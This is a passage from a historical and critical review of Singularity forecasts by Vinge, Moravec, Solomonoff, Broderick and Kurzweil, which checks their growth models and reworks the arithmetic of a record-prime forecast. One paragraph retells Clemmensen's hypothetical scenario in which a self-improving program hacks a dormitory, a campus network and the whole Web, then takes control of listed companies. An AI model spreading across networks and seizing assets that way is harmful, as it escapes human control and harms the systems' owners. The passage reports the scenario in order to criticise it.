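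His other routes to superhuman intelligence ease the problem somewhat. Besides AI, he listed computer networks that "wake up", interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. But Moravec's threshold has little to do with interfaces or biology, because making an existing brain somewhat more capable doesn't require a computer as powerful as a brain.

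Vinge also said what he would expect to see if he was wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, designers might never automate the work of making ever more complex chips, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. This is an unusually clear test for such a forecast, although performance could also level off for other reasons, such as heat.

### The software objection

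In 2003 Vinge added notes to his essay, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (2013). He still thought 2005 to 2030 was reasonable, but he now believed he had missed the strongest argument against a Singularity, which was that people might build hardware with the raw power of a brain and never learn to organize it. He turned this into a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware.

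If he is right, every doubling of hardware adds the same amount to what software can do. A millionfold improvement in hardware brings only twice the gain of a thousandfold improvement, and exponential growth in hardware produces only linear improvement in software. Progress would be slow, but machines could still reach the human level. The ratings of chess programs have risen in roughly this way, and the programs still overtook the world champion.

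The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised the software problem in 2000. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), cites him for the basic objection that doing what a brain does takes more than hardware.

Critics asked why half a century of faster computers had produced machines with barely the abilities of an insect. Moravec replied in 1998 that AI programs had not run on faster computers for most of that time. Between 1960 and 1990, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. AI researchers had started on some of the largest machines in the world. As funding tightened and research groups multiplied, they used the gains to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones, moving from million-dollar mainframes in the 1970s to $100,000 minicomputers and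 then $10,000 workstations, all with about the same speed. The power per program began to double every year only after 1990, when 1 MIPS cost $1,000 and there was no reason to buy anything cheaper.

Moravec drew evidence from computer vision and chess. With 1 MIPS, a vision program could track a white line, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Chess had escaped the freeze in computing power because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs went from terrible to world champion as the number of move sequences they could explore rose ten-millionfold. Carlsmith quotes Moravec's conclusion, from an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

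This weakens the comparison between the billionfold growth of hardware since 1970 and the modest gains in machine intelligence, since for twenty of those years AI programs had access to almost none of that growth. It shows that researchers needed more hardware, but not that hardware was all they lacked, and chess may overstate the value of hardware because looking further ahead so reliably improves play. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec recalled him joking that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

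The comments on Vinge's essay that Hanson collected in 1998 were just as divided about software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, guessed that the software might take as little as a few years once the hardware was adequate, but added that nobody could be sure. Alexander Chislenko thought that without better design methods, a millionfold increase in speed and memory would turn a program with the intelligence of an insect into "a lot of very fast insects".

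A better argument for Moravec's side is that faster hardware changes how people make software. He wrote that the best programs for a 1-MIPS machine were carefully written by hand, but programs for 100-MIPS machines had so many adjustable numbers that learning from examples set them better than a programmer could. If learning keeps working as programs grow, researchers can use computing power to produce part of the software, which will then arrive sooner after the hardware.

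Someone still has to pay for the learning. Moravec imagined factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the robots they trained. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10 billion FLOP to classify a picture and took about a billion times as many to train. Moravec's $1,000 covers the computer that runs a mind but not the one that trains it. A manufacturer can afford to spend much more on training because it can copy the result into every machine it sells, but the date at which training becomes affordable has to be calculated separately.

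### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff also thought the software was the bottleneck. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he estimated that a general theory of problem solving would take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. Machines with human ability in several fields might follow within another decade or so. He then asked what would happen when these machines joined the scientists who were making computers cheaper.

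If the first doubling in a speed explosion takes 18 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that 4.5, and the total never exceeds three years. Solomonoff himself started from a slower trend, with the cost of computing halving every four years, and used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1; x is the computing power that a dollar buys; and R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. In the first equation, a given amount of money buys more machine researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. The constant A is 0.1733, so x doubles every four years when c is 1.

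To estimate a date, he guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the whole computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would reduce that to about $100 million in 2025. If someone then spent $10 million a year, the equations would reach infinity about 11 years later, around 2036. In an afterthought to the paper, he said his brain figure might be 3 to 10 times too low, which would delay the date by 6 to 13 years on his trend. But he added that a large machine might need less computing power than he had assumed to match the whole community.

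Solomonoff claimed only that the research community would probably grow a hundredfold in those 11 years, and he did not take the infinity literally. Even that growth depends on the steepest part of the curve. In his equations, the community takes about five years to double and about ten to grow tenfold, and it passes a hundredfold only six weeks before the infinite point. By then, the computing power that a dollar buys is doubling every two weeks.

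For that to happen, machine researchers must be as useful as human ones, and factories must be able to build new designs as fast as the researchers produce them. There must also always be another technology to discover. Solomonoff acknowledged that steady progress had depended on vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits arriving in turn. He wrote that beyond the next few technologies there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

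The remaining assumption is that each doubling takes no more research than the last. Hanson disputed this in his comment on Vinge. People make the easy improvements first, so later ones get harder. The table shows how much this matters if the first doubling takes 18 months and every doubling makes the researchers twice as fast.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Intervals in months | Time to infinite speed |
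| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5, … | 3 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 18, 13.5, 10.1, … | 6 years |
| Twice as much | 18, 18, 18, … | Never |
| 2.5 times as much | 18, 22.5, 28.1, … | Never, and progress slows |

Hanson's evidence was that computers had been making engineers more productive for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks had also become harder. On Moravec's graph, the time it took computer speed per dollar to double fell from two years to one while chip designers were automating their work. This seems to contradict Hanson, but Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, and fiercer competition between computer makers had also improved speed per dollar.

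Vinge's logarithmic law would also remove the infinity. If machine researchers improve only with the logarithm of their hardware, the second equation becomes d(ln x)/dt = k ln x. Computing power then grows faster than any ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date.

The philosopher Max More, another of Hanson's commentators, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that thinking speed would be the bottleneck on progress, because very fast minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and work with slower people and companies.

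Chislenko distrusted the choice of curve. People had worried about population growth until it slowed, he wrote, then about energy use, then about expansion into space, and now they were watching computer speed and memory. He thought forecasters naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because that is when it grows fastest. He also recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

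## Broderick's The Spike, 1997 to 2001

By the mid-1990s the argument for a Singularity was scattered across essays, conference papers and science fiction. Damien Broderick, a novelist and critic with a doctorate in literary studies, brought it together in *The Spike*. The first edition came out in Australia in 1997, and SF Encyclopedia gives its subtitle as *Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*. A revised American edition followed in 2001, and he made the case more briefly in an essay, *Tearing Toward the Spike*. Broderick thought a Singularity was coming, but he repeatedly questioned whether to trust the curves used to predict it. In the 2001 edition he made a forecast about prime numbers that readers could check before the end of the year.

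### A vertical curve made of S-curves

For Vinge, the Singularity is the point where people can no longer foresee what superhuman minds will do, and progress at that point can have any finite speed. Broderick instead expected the rate of technological change to approach an asymptote, a vertical line that a curve such as a hyperbola gets closer to but never crosses.

Broderick did not expect any single technology to produce the Spike. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) retells a talk that Vinge gave to a computing society in San Diego in February 1995. Vinge granted that every exponential process eventually levels off, and that some collapse, like animal populations that outgrow their food. But he described progress in a broad field as "a superposition of saturating curves", in which another technology takes over when one flattens, so the total keeps rising. Broderick based his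 account of the Spike on the same idea.

Stacked S-curves can add up to almost any shape, however. Suppose each new kind of hardware makes computing about a thousand times faster, or ten doublings, before it levels off. If each kind lasts 20 years, speed doubles every two years indefinitely, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each lasts only three-quarters as long as the one before, the periods of 20 years, 15, 11¼ and so on add up to 80 years, and the curve goes vertical at that point. If each also supplies only half as many doublings as the one before, the total never exceeds 20 doublings, or about a million times the starting speed. A forecaster who expects a Spike therefore needs reasons to think that new kinds of hardware will keep arriving, at ever shorter intervals, without supplying fewer doublings.

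*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a later critique, argues that there are no exponentials in nature, only S-curves. Broderick accepted this for individual technologies but not for the sequence of technologies, though that sequence could itself turn out to be one large S-curve.

Broderick expected the sequence to speed up because of the runaway step. Once a human-level machine takes charge of its own development, he wrote, with its speed doubling "every eighteen months or much faster", a superhuman machine follows almost at once by historical standards. The argument depends on the words "or much faster", because a steady doubling every eighteen months is just exponential growth. The Spike requires the interval to shrink, and no data from before human-level machines can show whether it will.

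Broderick was not always this careful with other people's numbers. He repeated Vinge's example that the number of internet nodes was growing by 30 percent a month, along with the claim that this could continue for a long time. At that rate, the number would grow 23-fold in a year and more than 12,000-fold in three. Starting from a million nodes, the internet would have had over 12 billion three years later, about two for every person alive.

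### Futures with and without a Spike

*Tearing Toward the Spike* also covers four ways the forecast could fail. A catastrophe could end technological progress, or society could break down. Both would stop the trend for reasons unrelated to computers. Change could also stay slow, or machines could reach human-level intelligence and then stall.

The stall is the hardest of these for a believer in the Spike to dismiss, because it is consistent with nearly the whole hardware argument. In it, the trend continues, computers match the brain, and programmers find the right software, but the resulting machines are no better at improving themselves than human engineers are at improving machines. They might still transform the economy, since a factory could copy them and give a country a billion extra engineers. But if each further improvement were hard enough, even that many engineers would not produce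 runaway progress.

Broderick listed more ways of reaching a Spike than of missing one:

- ordinary progress in computing, leading to human-level AI and beyond it
- devices or drugs that augment human brains
- uploading, which means copying the structure of a brain into a computer that can run it
- an internet that becomes intelligent as a whole
- nanotechnology, or machinery that builds things molecule by molecule
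- biotechnology
- an AI that programmers deliberately design to rewrite and improve itself

Only some of the routes to Broderick's Spike depend directly on Moore's law. Uploading needs fast computers and a way to scan a brain in fine detail, while genetic changes to human intelligence might need little computing. A slowdown in chip progress would therefore not rule out the Spike, though it would invalidate Moravec's date.

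A long list of routes may make the outcome look more probable than it is. If each of the seven routes had a 20 percent chance of succeeding by some date, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 79 percent if the routes were independent, but only 20 percent if they all depended on the same thing. The routes are partly dependent, so the chance would fall between those figures. Nanotechnology, uploading and a self-improving AI would all draw on better computers, and all seven routes need a society that stays rich and stable enough to pay for research.

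The British mathematician Roger Penrose argued that consciousness, and real intelligence with it, depends on unknown physics in living neurons that lets them do what no computer can. This objection applies to most of the machine routes. In Broderick's account, Vinge answered that if the effect is physical, engineers can learn to build it too, perhaps after some extra decades of research. A Singularity would then still be possible, but trends in chip performance could not predict its date, because they don't show how long it would take to understand the unknown physics.

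The critic Russell Blackford, who later edited a book on artificial and uploaded minds with Broderick, objected that people may never pursue a feasible technology. The top speed of crewed vehicles, Stine's main example, stopped rising after Apollo 10 because governments had no pressing reason to pay for anything faster. Similarly, Moravec's early forecasts failed because nobody funded the crash programs they depended on.

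Broderick answered this kind of doubt by pointing to competition. He wrote that in a "ferocious market economy", chip makers are under huge commercial pressure to make the next processor smaller and faster, so they pay for research in many directions at once. He expected one of these efforts to produce the next advance, provided that one exists and researchers can discover it. This argument is stronger for chips, where each generation's sales fund the next, than for uploading, where half a copied brain may be of no use to any customer. Competition also can't produce an advance that physics doesn't allow, as Broderick acknowledged.

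Broderick expected the approach of the Spike to be visible within 10 or 20 years. He thought everything would be in question by 2030, or 2050 at the latest. The 1997 edition had placed the upturn in the middle of the 21st century. Vinge's window also ends in 2030, and the book reports it along with several other people's dates. If computing power doubles every two years, the 20 years between 2030 and 2050 allow for a thousandfold error in the hardware requirement.

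To show how far this was from official thinking, Broderick described a study that the US Air Force released in June 1996. More than 200 people took part directly, and some 2,000 more contributed over the internet. They produced 3,300 pages and six scenarios for 2025, including a world run by multinational corporations, one with a dominant China, and one in which 15 percent of humanity is rich and the rest has nothing to lose. The most futuristic, "Digital Cacophony", has exponential technological change, artificial organs and virtual reality, but nobody in it builds a mind better than a human one. The planners had consulted experts on nanotechnology, but Broderick still thought the result timid. However, a military planner has a good reason to leave out the Singularity, at least in Vinge's sense, because it's impossible to decide what to buy for a future that nobody can foresee.

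### Most of the change in the last year

The most confident forecaster in Broderick's book is Dan Clemmensen, who predicted in 1996 that a self-improving superintelligence would emerge on the internet before 1 May 2006. He thought progress was exponential between "thresholds" such as the printing press and the computer, each of which permanently raised the rate of growth by making human brains more productive. He expected people to eventually cross a threshold that let them produce further thresholds in rapid succession, making growth "hyper-exponential". He described this as an analogy rather than a mathematical model, and said that growth would not reach a true mathematical singularity but would be too fast for anyone to notice the difference.

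His scenario starts with a student at MIT who connects a decision-making program to a software engineering database. He has the combined system improve itself, then the operating system, then his hacking tools. He takes over the other computers in his dormitory, breaks into the campus network at about 4 a.m., and has the system running across the whole Web by 6 a.m. By the end of the trading day he controls a collection of companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Robin Hanson called the idea "wishful thinking", since computers had been joining the internet for years without any sign of takeoff. Broderick did not think this ruled out a critical level that nobody had yet reached. He was logically right, but the same reply would defend the theory however large the internet became.

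Clemmensen also argued that it is illogical to predict the date of a Singularity ten years ahead, and he applied this to his own prediction. He reasoned that if technology advances exponentially or faster, most of the change needed to bring about the Singularity will happen in the year before it. Broderick found the argument persuasive, though he called the 2006 date "preposterous".

If a quantity grows exponentially, the last year adds half of the final amount when the doubling time is one year, and 29 percent when it is two years. If growth is hyperbolic, the last year's share approaches 100 percent as the curve nears the vertical. So the premise holds for fast enough growth.

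Late growth does not by itself prevent a forecast. In 1965 Moore correctly forecast 65,000 components by 1975, based on yearly doubling, even though about half of them would be added in the final year. He could do so because the doublings were regular and the final year was only one of sixteen. Late growth prevents a forecast only if the forecaster cannot measure progress in doublings along the way, or if the final steps depend on a discovery that the trend does not cover. Clemmensen had both problems, since he had no scale for machine intelligence and thought the missing piece might be a single unexpected program.

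His argument does contain a practical warning. When progress toward a goal is exponential, people who judge it by how much they can see has been done will think there is plenty of time until very late. If progress doubles every year, it is only one-eighth of the way to the goal three years before reaching it.

### Broderick's test for a bogus curve

Broderick knew from Stine's essay how badly a curve could mislead, but in December 1996 he was still fairly gentle about it. In *Re: PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation*, a message to the futurists' mailing list on which Sullivan had recommended the essay, Broderick (1996) called Stine's forecasts "absurd hyper-predictions" but thought that something like them might come true with another 50 or 100 years. He had asked Stine for his current view of the forecasts, and Stine had replied only that science fiction was still too conservative.

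Broderick is harsher in the book. In *STINE* (Broderick 1997), a passage from the first edition that he posted to the same list, he calls the curves "totally bogus" because they link "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". He compares them with sports records. Athletes keep running faster because they eat and train better, but nobody concludes that a runner will one day cover a mile in a tenth of a second.

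He then asked whether this sobering point also made the Spike a mirage, and answered "Perhaps not." Like Stine, he reasoned that many trends under way would not stop until they had changed humanity forever.

Broderick's curve is at least as open as Stine's to the objection that it joins unrelated things. Stine linked the horse, the train, the airplane and the rocket, while a graph of computing speed per dollar links mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. A stack of S-curves is by definition a line drawn across separate technologies. Using a common unit doesn't set the computing graph apart, because a mile per hour also means the same thing for a horse and a rocket. If anything, Stine has the advantage, because he plotted speed, which anyone can measure, whereas the Spike is a rise in the rate of "technological change", which has no agreed unit.

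Physical limits give Broderick a better defense. Stine's forecast required speeds that physicists already knew to be impossible. Physics does not rule out computers that match the brain, since brains exist, weigh about three pounds and run on roughly the power of a dim light bulb. This makes the curve believable up to the human level, but there is no working example to support the vertical part above it. For that part, Broderick relies entirely on the claim that machines will speed up their own improvement.

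In the 2001 edition, Broderick turned from Stine's curves to those for computing. He wrote that extending any curve into the future is "nothing but guesswork and faith", and he conceded that Moore's law is a record of the past. He also wondered why the points on the graph of computing power per dollar lined up so neatly, since they come from different machines, laboratories and inventions. If the points were independent, he would have expected the rate of change to fluctuate or the line to bend sharply somewhere.

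Broderick's explanation was that an exponential is the next simplest curve to try after a straight line. This shows why forecasters try it but not why it fits. A better explanation is that the data points are not independent, because engineers start each chip from the previous one and the industry based its roadmap targets on the past trend. Thirty such points are therefore not thirty separate confirmations of a law.

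To sum up such doubts, Broderick proposed a "bogosity" scale, which measures how much wishful thinking and spin a claim contains, from 0 for none to 10 for complete nonsense. Evolution, quantum theory and relativity score 0, at least for now. Cold fusion, the supposed room-temperature nuclear reaction that excited the press in 1989, scores 8.9 or 9, and the flat Earth scores 10. Broderick provisionally gave 5 to parapsychology, near-term nanotechnology, and the curve of scientific progress toward a Singularity. The scale is a joke, but an enthusiast who uses it has to write down how much he distrusts his own subject. However, a score of 5 is not a probability, and no event could show that it should have been 3 or 7.

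### The prime-number forecast

Broderick offered a testable form of evidence for Moore's law by treating the size of the largest known prime number as an index of computing power. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Mathematicians first used an electronic computer to set the record in 1951, and in September 1996 the record prime had 378,632 digits. In 1997 someone estimated that a prime with a million digits would turn up within a decade. One with over two million digits turned up in June 1999.

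Broderick credited his analysis of the record to Greg Jones, an aerospace engineer in Silicon Valley. Using Jones's method, he estimated a nearly 80 percent chance that a three-million-digit prime would be found by November 2001.

A volunteer's computer found a Mersenne prime on 14 November. MathWorld (2001) reported that it had more than 3.5 million digits and was awaiting confirmation. Three weeks later GIMPS (2001), the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, announced that the prime had exactly 4,053,946 digits. Volunteers lend the project their computers' idle time. The finder, Michael Cameron, was a 20-year-old in Ontario. His ordinary PC took 45 days to test the number while he used the machine for other things.

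If "by November" includes the month itself, the forecast came true with about two weeks to spare. This shows that the people following the search understood its short-term pace, but a single forecast cannot show that 80 percent was the correct probability, because someone who had said 50 percent would have been just as right.

Broderick drew a much larger conclusion, that Moore's law was "holding up impressively well" and that the acceleration was getting faster. As part of his case, he wrote that going from a prime of nearly one million digits to one of more than two million in sixteen months was like doubling the original number every eleven seconds. The arithmetic is correct, but this is the wrong measure of acceleration, because every extra digit makes a number ten times larger and so even a steady addition of digits produces rapid doubling. Jones (2001), in *Re: record prime status*,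 repeated the calculation for the new record and got a doubling every 12 seconds. Between 2001 and 2024 the figure was about 6 seconds. By this measure the search has been twice as fast since Broderick's book as just before it, although growth in the number of digits has slowed sharply.

### Converting digits into computing

A better measure is the computing work each record takes. Nearly all of the records are Mersenne primes, which have the form 2ᵖ − 1, because a fast test exists for such numbers. The test starts with 4. Each step squares the current value, subtracts 2, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by the number being tested. After p − 2 steps, the number being tested is prime if the last remainder is 0. For 2⁵ − 1, which is 31, the sequence goes 4, 14, 8, 0, so 31 is prime.

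If p doubles, the number has twice as many digits and the test has twice as many steps. With the best multiplication methods, each step takes a little over twice as long, so each test takes about four times the work. The searcher also has to test more candidates, because Mersenne primes become rarer. Caldwell's *FAQ: Where is the Next Mersenne Prime?* describes a conjecture by the mathematicians Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance. It implies that there are on average about 1.8 Mersenne primes each time the number of digits doubles, so the number of candidates per discovery roughly doubles too. Altogether, twice the digits takes about eight times the work, which means the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of digits.

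Caldwell's *The Largest Known Prime by Year* lists a 79-digit prime from 1951 as the first record of the computer era. From then until 2001, the number of digits in the record prime doubled every 3.2 years. Each doubling of the digits takes three doublings of effort, so the effort doubled about every 13 months. From 2001 to 2024, when the record reached 41,024,320 digits, the number of digits doubled about every 7 years and the effort about every 27 months.

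The average for 1951 to 2001 combines two very different periods, although this looks like a straight line that broke just after Broderick pointed to it. The starting point is also misleading. The record jumped from 79 digits to 687 by October 1952, mostly because Raphael Robinson wrote a program to test Mersenne numbers on a new machine. The table starts after that jump.

| Period | Record at start (digits) | Record at end (digits) | Digits doubled every | Effort doubled every |
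| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1952–1996 | 687 | 378,632 | 4.8 years | 19 months |
| 1996–2001 | 378,632 | 4,053,946 | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| 2001–2024 | 4,053,946 | 41,024,320 | 6.9 years | 27 months |

For the first 44 years, when the records came from single large computers, the effort grew at about the rate people usually quote for Moore's law. It then grew about 1,200-fold in five years. Computers that doubled in speed every 18 months would have increased it only about elevenfold in that time, which leaves a factor of roughly 110 to explain. These figures are rough because luck affects when a prime turns up and the formula describes an average search.

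Most of the extra factor came from using more computers. The 1996 record was the last set on a Cray supercomputer. GIMPS had begun that January, and by late 2001 it ran on a commercial network of more than 205,000 machines. According to the GIMPS announcement, finding the new prime took 13,000 years of computer time, equivalent to more than 5,000 PCs running day and night since the previous record. Better mathematics also helped. In the early 1990s Richard Crandall of Apple found a way to double the speed of the test's large multiplications, and the project's founder, George Woltman, wrote a very efficient program around it.

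The acceleration that impressed Broderick was real, but it came mostly from the growing number of people taking part. Owners of idle PCs can join a project only once, so further growth has to come from faster machines or new recruits. This is one of the S-curves his theory described, and he read its steep part as evidence that the long trend was speeding up.

If the record prime's digit count had kept doubling every 3.2 years after 2001, it would have reached about 580 million in 2024, 14 times the actual number. Finding a prime that large would have taken nearly 3,000 times as much computing as finding the actual record. Bad luck does not explain the shortfall. Under the spacing conjecture, searchers should have expected to find about six Mersenne primes after the 2001 record, up to and including the 2024 one, but they found thirteen.

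The slowdown also reflects more than chip speed. The latest record prime came after almost six years, when the volunteer Luke Durant found it on 12 October 2024 (GIMPS 2024). AMS's *Tony's Take October 2024* (2024) explains that Durant had organized a move from ordinary processors to graphics chips, which do many calculations at once. According to Centrum.cz's *Počítač objevil prvočíslo se 41 miliony číslic*, he used thousands of them in data centers in 17 countries. Popular Science's *Man spent $2 million to find new largest prime number* reports that he spent about $2 million. Because the record depends on chip speed, program design, the number of volunteers and the money one enthusiast is willing to spend, Broderick could not use its rise to confirm Moore's law, nor does its later slowdown refute the law.

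Caldwell learned the same lesson when he tried to forecast the first billion-digit prime. His predictions were reasonable in the early days of GIMPS, but the last one was "way off", and he stopped making them. He now thinks a useful forecast has to track the number of people taking part, because only current participants will find the next prime.

### Reception and the 2012 restatement

Publishers Weekly called the revised edition a "freewheeling analysis" and thought it might bring the debate closer to the mainstream. The reviewer also noted Broderick's admission that many otherwise sympathetic scientists doubted the idea. The review's examples suggest why. Besides faster computers, the book covers paint that changes color on command, the revival of frozen patients, and "Santa Claus machines" that can build anything from a teacup to a starship out of common materials. Evidence about computing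 speed supports very little of this, and a reader could easily extend justified confidence in Moore's law to forecasts that had no trend behind them.

Broderick returned to the subject in *Terrible Angels* (2012), a paper on science fiction and the Singularity in an issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on Chalmers's argument. It opens more darkly, with economies close to disaster and the last Space Shuttle on its way to a museum. Broderick suggested that these setbacks might be only a brief dip in a curve that was still remaking the future. He may be right, but a believer can call any setback a dip unless he says in advance how long a dip can last.

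Broderick kept the stack of S-curves, in which each curve rises faster than the last and replaces it as it flattens, but he now wrote that such a history leaves no pattern from which to form reasonable expectations, "merely opacity". This brings him close to Vinge's idea of a limit to prediction, and it is hard to combine with a date. Nobody can extend the succession of technologies to 2030 or 2050 unless it has a pattern, and if it is regular enough to extend, the future is not wholly opaque, at least until the machines take over the work.

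Broderick died in Portugal on 19 April 2025, five years before the earlier of his two dates.

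## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the dispute over milestones

Unlike Broderick, who never wrote down an equation for the Spike, Ray Kurzweil wrote one and used it to predict specific years. Kurzweil had invented systems that recognize printed text and speech, and he began modeling technology trends in the 1970s because he thought most inventions fail through bad timing. His "law of accelerating returns" is the claim that information technologies improve exponentially, and at a rising rate, across successive kinds of hardware. He supported it with charts of computing speed per dollar and of milestones in the history of life and technology. The two charts imply different curves, although he treated them as showing the same process, and the milestone chart is much weaker evidence.

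### Five kinds of hardware on one chart

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 famous calculators and computers by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The chart starts with electromechanical machines like those used in the 1890 US census. It continues through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits, the only one of the five technologies to which Moore's law applies.

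Like Moravec's graph, Kurzweil's chart curves upward even on a semi-log scale. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The industry took ninety years to offer its first million instructions per second for $1,000, and by 2001, according to Kurzweil, it was adding another million every day.

The chart let Kurzweil accept that Moore's law would end without giving up his forecast. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, when their features would be a few atoms wide. Engineers would then build circuits in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes, just as they had moved from relays to vacuum tubes and then to transistors. Vinge and Broderick also relied on this stack of S-curves. However, four past changes of hardware are a small sample, and machines are often famous because they were fast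 for their time. Researchers later tested the acceleration on larger data sets.

Kurzweil extended the law to any process that uses the products of one stage to make the next, including biological evolution. Critics often compare exponential growth to rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil replied that technology draws on its own improving tools and on human ingenuity, and that the limits of matter and energy would not constrain its growth this century.

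One of Kurzweil's better examples is the Human Genome Project. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, so a fifteen-year deadline seemed absurd to many of them. The project finished slightly early. If output doubles every year, the work is complete in the fourteenth year. The exponential forecast was clearly more accurate than the linear one in this case, though the biochemists had a precisely defined task that more and faster machines could finish.

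### From knowledge to a double exponential

The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), derives the growth of computing from two assumptions. Let V be the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to speed, because better computers help people design the next ones:

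V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which has the solution W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). Knowledge and speed therefore grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time.

To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil added the resources that society spends on computing, N. He assumed that they also grow exponentially, and that knowledge now grows in proportion to resources times speed:

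N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of knowledge is the factor multiplying W on the right, and it now rises exponentially. The logarithm of W therefore grows exponentially too, apart from a constant, which makes W a "double exponential". Its doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so W is finite at every date. (The 2001 version of the algebra ends in an exponent proportional to t², which grows more slowly than a double exponential. The appendix fixes this.)

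Kurzweil then fitted a double exponential to his 49 machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, his formula is:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

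The formula has the right general shape, but it does not support the model meant to explain it. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so ten times the spending should produce ten times the growth rate. Kurzweil wrote that the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to revenues of over a trillion dollars a year. If those early projects together cost $100 million a year, spending had risen ten-thousandfold by 2005, but the growth rate in his formula only doubled between 1945 and 2005. If the model has the right variables, nearly all of the extra money went into keeping progress going as it became harder, and very little into speeding it up. The equations have no term for rising difficulty, which economists later tried to measure.

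In the appendix, Kurzweil also explains why he did not predict a true mathematical singularity. If knowledge, W, grew at a rate proportional to W², it would become infinite at a finite date, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. Kurzweil found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he thought the data fitted a double exponential. He suggested that the growth rate is closer to W ln W, by analogy with computer networks. When the internet doubles in size, it becomes more useful to each user, but not twice as useful.

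If the equation uses W², each doubling of knowledge doubles the growth rate, and the curve becomes vertical at a finite date. If it uses W ln W, each doubling adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate, so knowledge grows as a double exponential and the curve never becomes vertical. Which one is right depends on how much more productive researchers become as knowledge accumulates, and the value of a network to its users is weak evidence about that.

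### The dates 2023, 2029 and 2045

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The 2005 book lowers this to 10¹⁶, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹.

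In Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023 and 10¹⁹ in 2031. If the brain's capacity is 10¹⁴, as Moravec estimates, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of a brain in about 2017. The curve is so steep that a 100,000-fold difference between estimates of the brain's capacity changes that date by only about 15 years.

The assumption that the doubling time keeps shrinking matters more, especially for distant dates. The table shows when $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain and when it would buy that of ten billion, Kurzweil's figure for the human race.

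| Doubling time after 2000 | One brain (10¹⁶) | Human race (10²⁶) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps shrinking, as in the formula | 2023 | 2049 |
| Stays at 14 months | 2026 | 2066 |
| Returns to two years | 2044 | 2110 |

Another assumption is easy to miss. From 2000 onward, the 2001 essay counts a type of calculation suited to imitating neural connections, which Kurzweil took to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary one. He put the value of this at about six years. (What $1,000 actually buys today is a separate question.)

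Kurzweil thought machine intelligence would require the right software as well as fast hardware, and he expected programmers to get that software mainly by copying the brain's design. In 2005 he wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that researchers had already modeled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected good models of all of them by the mid-2020s. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

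Kurzweil has no chart of progress in understanding the brain to support this part of the forecast. Better scanners produce more data about the brain, but nobody had shown that understanding grows at the same rate, and Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen later argued that it does not. Kurzweil set the 2029 date several years after his hardware date to allow time for software, so it depends less on his computing curve than its precision suggests.

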